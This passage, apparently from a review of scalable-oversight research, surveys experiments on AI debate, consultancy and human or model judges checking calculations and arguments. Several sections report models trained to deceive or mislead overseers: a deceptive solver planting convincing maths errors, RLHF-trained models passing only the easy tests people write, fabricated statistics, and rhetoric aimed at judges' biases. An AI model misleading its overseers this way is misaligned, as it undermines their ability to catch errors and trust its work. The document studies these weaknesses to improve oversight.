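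The judges caught a wrong consultant little more than a third of the time. In signal detection terms, their discrimination (d′) was about 0.67 and their criterion (c) about 0.66, so they were poor at telling right from wrong and also inclined to trust the consultant. With the same discrimination and a neutral criterion, they would have been right about 63% of the time, assuming normal curves of equal width and treating all the judges as one. Excessive trust therefore accounts for only about three of the ten percentage points by which consultancy trailed debate. Most of the gap seems to come from judges telling the two answers apart better when both had an advocate, and a warning to be more suspicious would not have closed it.

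Debate's advantage over consultancy was mainly that fewer judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer. Among the very confident ones, 13.1% switched after a debate and 26.7% after a consultancy. Among the unconfident ones, 11.8% switched after a debate and 40.7% after a consultancy. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong. Of those who were wrong and very confident, a third switched to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

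Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured the judges' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after talking to a single AI system they scored worse than if they had said 50% every time.

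None of this tested calculation. Debaters most often pointed to conflicting evidence, some of it presumably numerical, but judges ruled on the claim, not on any figure offered to support it.

Carro and colleagues instead asked about technologies that few people follow, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each of their 507 participants did only one session, so nobody could learn from an earlier debate. In the basic version, a participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single consultant, voted on a related statement that the debaters had not discussed, or talked about the debate in a group.

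| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after the debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| One judge, debate, then a related statement | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Majority of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Three judges, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Judges who then discussed the debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
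| Judges who then discussed it with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the basic debate and the two voting methods produced statistically significant gains. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% came from 23 of 92 judges changing their answers, 19 to the right one and four to the wrong one. This is good evidence that the debates moved judges in the right direction, but weaker evidence that they ended up reliable. With 92 judges, the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way, so the final accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance or from the 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, which makes its improvement look more impressive than its final score. An experimenter would need nearly 400 judges for each procedure to detect a real ten-point difference with reasonable reliability.

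A few of the statements in this study depend on a number. In one pair, the American supercomputer Frontier was either the first public machine to reach a billion billion calculations per second or the first to reach a level a thousand times lower. In another, a consulting firm's forecast for 2030 was either several thousand working quantum computers or the first one. These are simple input errors that judges would catch by looking up the fact. The instructions forbade participants from consulting any sources, so they had to rely on the debaters and their existing beliefs.

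Debates changed judges' minds at fairly similar rates in the two studies. In Carro and colleagues' basic debate, 35% of the judges who started out wrong ended up right, and 11% of those who started out right ended up wrong. For the judges with mainstream beliefs in Rahman and colleagues' debates, the corresponding figures were 43% and 13%.

If debates corrected judges at those rates, only 38% to 45% would give the right verdict after a debate about a formula error that almost everyone makes, such as the one about 95 in 100 physicians made in David Eddy's informal study. There is no strong reason to expect the same rates. An opponent who counts out the 981 people with positive tests may be far more convincing than one who cites a study about masks, or a judge may find the count confusing and stay with the familiar 90%. But the experiments so far give no reason to assume that a debate will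 correct most people who start with the wrong formula.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. They offer this to explain why debate did little for most of their AI judges but clearly helped those in Khan and colleagues' study, who could not have known the answers in advance. It would also fit the high accuracy of the human judges on the hidden stories, about which they had no prior beliefs. An arithmetic slip might resemble the stories, since few people have a prior belief about what 9% of 9,900 is. A formula error would be more like the cases where debate has to overturn a belief.

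### Voting and discussion

Majority voting gave the largest gains in Carro and colleagues' study. After participants had judged the debates individually, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted how often the majority was right.

Part of the improvement comes from majority voting itself, which amplifies whichever way individual judges lean. Groups were therefore right less often than the average individual before the debate and more often after it. In the three experiments that supplied these verdicts, about 59% of individual judges were right after reading the debate. By Condorcet's reasoning, a majority of three such judges would be right 63% of the time if their errors were independent, and the actual figure was 62.5%. These results show no sign of the heavily shared errors found in panels of AI judges, but with only 72 groups, a moderate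 overlap would be easy to miss.

Weighting the votes by confidence produced the correct verdict in two more groups out of 72. Confidence was still somewhat informative. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were correct, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. A developer with plenty of debates might accept that loss and train only on confident verdicts. The danger is that people make some mistakes confidently, and confusing a test's detection rate with the chance of illness may well be one of them.

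Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, two to four people and a neutral coordinator talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person exchanged short messages with two AI systems that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

Discussion might help more when people are checking a calculation, because one person can redo a multiplication and show the others the result, and they can repeat it themselves. The people in these groups had nothing to recompute and were not allowed to look anything up, so they could only compare impressions of the same debate.

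### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

Liu and colleagues designed arguments around particular weaknesses in human judgement, which nobody had done in the studies above, even though the debaters there tried to win. They wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques and compared the verdicts of 369 people, each of whom read a single debate.

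| Technique | What the rewritten side did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Leaned on information introduced early | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a hasty generalisation | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
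| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The techniques worked as a group, but no single one had a statistically significant effect. The four estimates are close together and each is very uncertain, so the table does not show that verbosity is the most dangerous technique or that jargon alone misleads people.

The way Liu and colleagues built the debates probably affected the result in both directions. They first tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, which selects for manipulations that work, at least on models. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was answering the original argument and could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. Debate is supposed to protect the judge by allowing such replies, so the 8.6 points may overstate the effect against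 an opponent who could respond. On the other hand, a debater trained over many rounds could find techniques that work better than these four.

Only about 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. Recognising the manipulation may have made judges discount that side's argument, but judges who disbelieved an argument for other reasons may also have been more likely to call it biased.

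Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap appears larger than the effect of any of the rhetorical techniques, but speaking order may not have caused it. The same side always spoke first within each story, so the 63% comes from two stories and the 41% from the other two, and the gap could exist because one pair was harder to judge.

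Those two figures give an overall accuracy of roughly 52%, barely above chance. Both debaters worked from the same story and were told to stick to its facts, so the judges could not find the right answer by catching a false statement and had to decide which reading of the facts was better. Among the 242 people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. This is consistent with the idea that judges do better when they concentrate on something specific, though people who reason well may simply be more likely to look at physical evidence.

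None of the four techniques involved a number, but some have obvious numerical versions. A hasty generalisation from data produces an input error, for example when a debater applies the illness rate among clinic patients to the whole population. A debater could also bury one wrong multiplication among twenty correct ones, or describe a figure in terms so technical that few people see which quantity it measures. It is unknown whether these would move judges by more or less than 8.6 points. Readers of the detective debates had no definite way to resist the techniques, whereas a judge with a calculator could redo the buried multiplication, but would first have to suspect the right line.

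### Code questions for people who cannot program

A project at New York University, described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, came close to testing calculation directly. The researchers wanted judges who lacked a relevant skill, not just access to a text, so they hired people who could not program and asked them about code. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. For example, a function might add up the squares of the odd numbers in a list. Given 3, 4 and 5, it returns 34, but a debater on the wrong side might defend 50, which includes the square of 4.

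Finding a function's output is a calculation, so every wrong answer in this set-up was an incorrect result of a calculation. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate plausible but incorrect outputs and gave the judge a search engine. They ran two pilots with five judges. Each pilot consisted of ten debates and ten consultancies on a handful of questions.

The researchers dropped the project because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. On easy questions, models trained to be helpful and honest could not argue competently for a false output. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, used in the second pilot, refused to help when the instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers removed every such hint.

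They also tried giving the models a record of how the code ran, including its variables' values along the way. For the dishonest side, another copy of Claude altered this record until it led to the false output. The altered record is very close to a planted quantitative error, since at least one value in its chain of intermediate values must be wrong. An honest opponent could have shown the judge the first false value, much as in the halving procedure. But the record did not help much, and the models continued to make obvious mistakes.

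As a result, judges did well even in consultancy, where there was no opponent. The researchers concluded that the test was invalid, not that debate had failed. An experiment can show the benefit of a second debater only if a dishonest debater arguing alone can fool judges. The judges' high scores are also not evidence that non-programmers are good at catching wrong calculations, because the arguments for the wrong answers were so weak.

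The judges made little use of the search engine, visiting an average of 0.95 websites per session in the first pilot and 0.7 in the second. They may not have needed it because the mistakes were so obvious. Still, experimenters who give judges a calculator should record whether they use it, since judges may not check the numbers even when they have the tool to do so.

Any study of planted errors will face the same difficulty with debaters. Carro and colleagues, using a much newer model, still worried that debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position, so they required each side to keep to one consistent line of argument. Researchers can also write the flawed argument in advance, as Liu and colleagues did with their rhetorical techniques, which guarantees an error of a known kind in a known place. But a debater given a prepared mistake may defend it less skilfully than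 one that has learned through training which mistakes people miss.

### Experts settling disputes over mathematics

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people rule on alleged errors in mathematics, which is the closest match to the judge's task in a quantitative debate. They wanted to rank AI models on problems too hard for people to mark in full. Eight models wrote 352 questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answered one another's, producing 2,464 answers. The model that wrote a question could then accept an answer or challenge it by pointing to a specific fault, such as an algebraic mistake or a counterexample.

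If one model challenged another's solution, the two could argue for up to five turns each, and the remaining models voted on whether the alleged fault was real. A unanimous vote settled the matter. Otherwise, a person read the allegation, the evidence for it and the exchange, and decided. That person had to judge only the disputed point rather than the whole solution, as the theory of debate recommends.

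The rules also let a challenger win by showing that an answer left out important steps, used undefined symbols or relied on a computation that would take too long to verify. In a quantitative debate, a similar rule would require debaters to show the working for the results they state. It would not help against a formula error in clearly presented working, and the judge would have to recognise when a missing step matters.

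The judges in this study all had a master's degree or a doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including AI models, and could skip questions outside their competence. When a judge was unsure, a second person reviewed the verdict, and a third broke any tie. The work took about 90 hours in total.

The study did not measure how accurate the human verdicts were, though the judges' expertise and the help they had give reason to expect good ones. The models had made the errors on their own, so there was no list of planted mistakes to compare with the rulings. Marro and colleagues assumed that judges would never uphold a false allegation, and they used the human verdicts as the standard for assessing AI judges. If the experts were sometimes wrong about a disputed step, their mistakes would have affected the rankings undetected.

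## Experiments in which people check a single model's work

In these experiments, people check one model's answer without an opposing model to point out mistakes. This measures error detection more directly than most debates do, because people must judge whether the reasoning they see is correct. Some experiments used school mathematics or statistics. Others used stories, programs, law and surgery, and are more informative about when people trust a model than about how well they check a calculation.

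### Convincing mistakes in school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write mathematics that a hurried person could check. They used word problems for schoolchildren. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45.

A large model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family acted as a helpful solver or a deceptive one, depending on its instructions. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored the solutions. Training ran in rounds:

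1. The solver writes several solutions to each problem, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong.
2. The verifier, which took about a thousandth as much computing power to build as the solver, learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
3. The solver practises against the verifier. The helpful solver earns rewards for correct solutions that score highly, and the deceptive solver for wrong solutions that score highly.
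4. The new solutions, including wrong ones that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's next round of training.

Ideally, the verifier accepts every solution from a helpful solver that is always right (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution that a deceptive solver of the same type could write (soundness). Real models only approximate this, but the verifier became harder to fool. In later rounds, the deceptive solver needed more training before its wrong solutions scored as well as correct ones.

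Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that suited the small verifier also suited people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and analysed 15,983 verdicts. Each person saw roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accepting or rejecting everything would have scored about 50%.

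For comparison, the researchers trained a solver only to reach the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were usually right. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

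As the helpful solver went through rounds of training, people became more accurate at judging its solutions and needed less time. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The tradeoff was that the helpful solver's mathematical accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the solver trained purely for correctness.

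People became worse at judging the deceptive solver's work as its training went on, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue alone could have caused the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed because learning or fatigue could have affected the results.

The deceptive solver made more than one kind of quantitative error. In an early example published by OpenAI, it correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an arithmetic error that most adults would catch. In a later round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in that solution is correct, so a checker has to reread the problem to find the error.

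Later solutions contained arithmetic errors too. In one example from Kirchner and colleagues, two flatmates need enough paint to cover 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solver divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons when three would be enough. Someone estimating the division in their head could easily miss the error. The paper doesn't report human accuracy by type of error, so we can't tell from it whether people missed more arithmetic errors or more misread problems.

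This is the most direct evidence on how the way a calculation is presented affects how well people can check it. A debate judge could probably do better, since they might have a calculator and more than 45 seconds. But these were problems for children, and catching a formula error in a medical or financial argument may require knowledge that a judge lacks even with more time.

The experiment is also more than two years old, and its closest successor, Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), did not test people. It trained one model to get the right answer and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a model trained in roughly the original way was right 22.3% of the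 time.

Kim and Lee therefore removed the loss of accuracy, and the translated solutions looked shorter and better organised. But the translator also preserved the solver's mistakes, and the solver was wrong 43% of the time. Tidier solutions help a judge only if they make those mistakes easier to spot, and nobody can know whether they do without a human trial.

### Models trained to win approval

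In the mathematics experiment, researchers deliberately rewarded one solver for being wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval could make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. They used this training on small models, now long outdated, that answered questions about stories and wrote programs, and compared people's verdicts on the models' work before and after.

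For the stories, 35 people had three minutes to read an answer, consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The models trained on the stories learned from one of two automatic substitutes for human raters, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments about such stories and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users.

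| Task and source of reward | Wrongful acceptance before training | Wrongful acceptance after | All verdicts wrong before | All verdicts wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work more often. In the first of these set-ups, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The students had not become less careful, since they spent slightly longer on each program after training than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

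The programming result is the most relevant to checking calculations, because the students could check the output themselves. Wen and colleagues noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. After this training, its wrong programs could pass every test that people wrote while failing many harder ones. Its code also became more complicated, which made people rely more on their tests. A debate judge who always spot-checks the easiest line of a calculation could have the same problem with a debater trained to win.

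The story models sometimes supported wrong answers with numbers. In one example, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated evidence, a model defended an answer about academic publishing with estimates of how much free access to research would add to national economies. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. Before training, the model had defended the same answer without figures.

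Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training caused all of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic raters never saw the stories. Under those conditions, a model can only learn to sound right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

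Chandna and colleagues replicated only the story set-up with general preferences, and they did not repeat the human study. They also found that cutting the stories did not fully explain the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern did not return. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. In the version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

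The original team replied in the same post that many developers cut long texts during training. They had withheld the stories from the raters to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique weakens the claim that normal training teaches models to mislead. It weakens the evidence about people much less, since they did accept most of the wrong answers about stories and nearly half of the wrong programs. The faulty set-up also resembles debate in one way. A debater assigned to defend a false answer cannot win by being right either, so training will reward whatever persuades the judge.

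### Deferring to a model that is usually right

People who check a model's work usually have some idea of how reliable the model is, and that can stop them checking. In *Confirmation bias* (conference version 2026), Recchia and colleagues told people that the model was usually but not always right. In the preliminary study, 192 people each answered four hard questions after chatting with a model.

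| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who first read arguments for both answers | 73% |

People who only chatted with the model did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who first read its arguments for both answers came close to the model's score, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. An extended version by Recchia and colleagues adds that showing both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This is mild support for debate, though these people still did no better than if they had believed the model every time. (The two versions of the paper differ on whether people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.)

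For the main study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and paid them to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions concerned contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. None of these subjects is mainly about calculation. For each question, participants did the following:

1. They stated how likely they thought each of two answers was.
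2. They read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
4. They gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look into when checking each answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly. At 20 minutes per question, each person did about 16 hours of research and was no more accurate than someone who had copied the model's answers. Participants must have rejected at least as many right answers as they caught wrong ones.

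The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so they had some sense of the errors, but too little to change many verdicts. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One leaned towards its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The lists of things to look into were not much help either. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

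Searching for contradictions may work even less well for a formula error such as the 90% in the medical example, because a source would confirm the figure. But for an input error, 20 minutes could be enough to find out where the number came from.

Deferring to the model can also make people look like better checkers than they are. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggested that people had often answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

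Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 75%, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%. This is higher than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't found any errors in the model's reasoning. The advantage shrinks as the model improves, because there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model cannot.

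In the transcripts for factual questions, people took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they didn't question the model at all. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that questioning was useless, since people probably asked more about harder questions. On questions about long stories, which nobody could have answered from memory, conversation length made no significant difference.

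Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI that found similar results. Teams of people and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When the AI system was better, adding a person usually lowered performance. Recchia and colleagues also knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than they would have in open consultancy with a leading model.

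### Learners who met planted errors in statistics

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the material. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it.

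Learners had, on average, only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), published by Li's university. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

We can't infer much about discrimination from the 15% alone. If learners also reported 2% of the chatbot's correct replies, d′ would be about 1.0, which is better than the 0.78 of judge A in the earlier example. If they reported 10% of correct replies, d′ would be only about 0.25. Learners may also have noticed errors without reporting them. But the errors hurt their practice results, and they probably wouldn't have done so badly if they had spotted them.

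Many learners checked a reply only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew, according to Stevens News. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Checking only apparent conflicts is a reasonable way for an expert to save time, but a beginner may know too little to notice a conflict, or may share the chatbot's misconception. Unlike these learners, a debate judge would at least hear an opponent dispute the error.

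A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested changes to how the chatbot wrote. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners were less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. The constant uncertainty may have worked mainly by making learners more suspicious of all replies, including correct ones.

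Errors in everyday use are much rarer than in these experiments, at least in tutoring. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in British classrooms reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, and flagged five as factually wrong. In one, the model gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed it to 3. The count includes only errors the tutors noticed, and at about one in 700 messages, they got little practice at finding them.

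Statistics seems to be harder for models. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 7% of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on exam answers. The error rate was 2.6% when the student's answer was right and 11% when it was wrong. The students who answered wrongly most needed correct feedback, and were probably the least able to recognise a mistake in it.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

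Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offered one reason why people still miss errors when they have a textbook, a search engine or 20 minutes of paid time. They argued that an explanation helps people who take advice from an AI system only if it makes the advice easier to check. In the medical example, citing the test's detection rate explains the answer of 90% but doesn't help the judge check it, while counting the people who test positive does.

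Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish an explanation, which describes how a model reached its answer whether or not the answer is right, from a legible solution, which lets someone verify the answer. Their results fit Fok and Weld's argument well. The solver trained only for correctness showed plenty of working, yet people took longer to judge its solutions and made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that when programs became harder to read, people stopped following the logic and relied on tests that the programs could pass.

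However, the time and effort that checking takes cannot be the only obstacle. Recchia and colleagues paid people to spend 20 minutes on each question, and the extra research still did not make them more accurate than the model. Participants needed to know what would count as evidence against the answer, and an easier search would not have taught them that.

Making answers feel easy to check is also risky. In Wen and colleagues' example, the publishing statistics gave the evaluator something concrete to agree with, and the evaluator became more confident in a wrong answer. Some conclusions are also hard to support in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but cannot readily justify to someone else. Calculations are better suited to checking because a solver can write out every step.

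A criticism can make an answer easier to check than a justification does, because it directs the person to a possible fault. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw criticisms written by a model. This result concerned prose, and a critic that objects to everything would also raise the number of flaws people report. A useful test for calculations would include a critic that sometimes objects to a correct line, to see whether people recompute the line before they believe the objection.

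## Experiments with weaker models judging mathematical arguments

Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of human judging for one study of debate. To avoid that work, many researchers use a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls for their 2024 experiments, and Elasky and colleagues put the cost of one debate, after the first answer had been generated, at anywhere from less than a cent to $1.55. Training debaters with human judges would be even harder, because every practice attempt needs a verdict.

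The model standing in for a human judge has to be weaker than the debaters, because it imitates a person supervising a system that knows more. Mathematics suits these experiments because researchers know the right answer, can hide it from the judge, and can count the judge's mistakes exactly. This requires a reliable answer key. In earlier debates about programming questions, Elasky and a colleague found that wrongful acceptances reached 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and a later review found at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 questions.

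Model judges have faced real quantitative errors, but their verdicts are direct evidence only about models.

### Judges that missed a correct objection

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks to compare debate, consultancy and a judge answering alone. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from that model down to the much smaller Gemma 7B. All of these models are long outdated.

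The mathematics task used word problems for schoolchildren. An older Gemini model wrote 32 short programs to solve each problem, and the researchers paired one program that gave the right answer with one that gave a wrong answer. Each debater defended one program, and the judge could not run either. A computer does the arithmetic in such programs, so the mistakes in the wrong ones were more likely to be formula errors or misread figures than arithmetic slips.

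Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task, including mathematics. This is a weak comparison because the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Debate compared much less favorably with a judge answering alone. On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, including mathematics, GPT-3.5 gained from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The weakest judge and the strongest, which was as capable as the debaters, both did worse with debate than without it. Extra rounds of debate didn't help. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or reduced its accuracy, perhaps because it relied on its own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'.

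The researchers then read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Half came from a logic task in which the judge had to work out whether a conclusion followed from a list of simple facts, such as "Fae is a cat". The researchers had created the wrong answers by planting logical rather than numerical errors in correct chains of reasoning, changing "is" to "is not" or vice versa.

In 11 of the 12 failed logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The twelfth failed because the honest side debated poorly. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw, but the judge did not act on it. This is a problem for the theory of debate, which depends on the judge recognising a false step once led to it. The other 12 failures, on questions about common misconceptions, had more varied causes, and in six the question was ambiguous. Because the researchers selected only failures,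 these figures do not measure how often a judge ignores a correct objection.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic improves the judge's verdict. One copy of a model proposed an answer, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic. The tasks were competitive programming problems and visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids.

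They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 for wrong answers, for example, combines the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of zero for wrong answers, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 50%.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
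|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, wrongful acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false alarms stayed roughly level. One success involved a formula error in a program that had to build a branching diagram with n points whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. After the critic gave the correct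 minimum, the judge tried three points with a requested total of 3, found that the branch sizes added up to 5, and rejected the program.

A debate judged by gpt-oss-20B had the opposite outcome. The program returned 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input but misreported the program's output as 0. The judge then wrote a table of checks that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

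According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism instead of taking the critic's word for it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The checking rates are also approximate. They cover only correct verdicts, and they come from a review of the transcripts that another model did and no person checked.

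With a critic present, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict every time would have done about as well. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained it to win, so these results show that a judge can benefit from a cooperative critic, but not that it could resist a dishonest one.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. Adding a second independent consultant did not produce a similar gain.

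Telling a judge to check carefully can make its judgments worse. The original instructions for the programming tasks told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example. Some judges responded by inventing counterexamples, often making arithmetic mistakes partway through, and then rejected programs that both debaters had correctly accepted. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score by about 8 points and hardly changed its debate score, which cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. However, the same change lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20B. Replacing the Qwen judge with a stronger one while keeping the original instructions cut the advantage to 3.3 points.

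Elasky and colleagues also tried mathematics, but left it out of their main results after seeing debates like one about handing out sweets to 25 students. The proposer added the numbers from 0 to 24 and got 300. The critic endorsed this answer and called the arithmetic verified. The sum is correct, but the official answer to the problem is different. The critic had checked the arithmetic but not whether it was the right calculation for the problem, which is how formula errors go undetected. In another debate, the final number was right, but the critic had accepted an essential step without proof.

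### Training a solver to convince the judge

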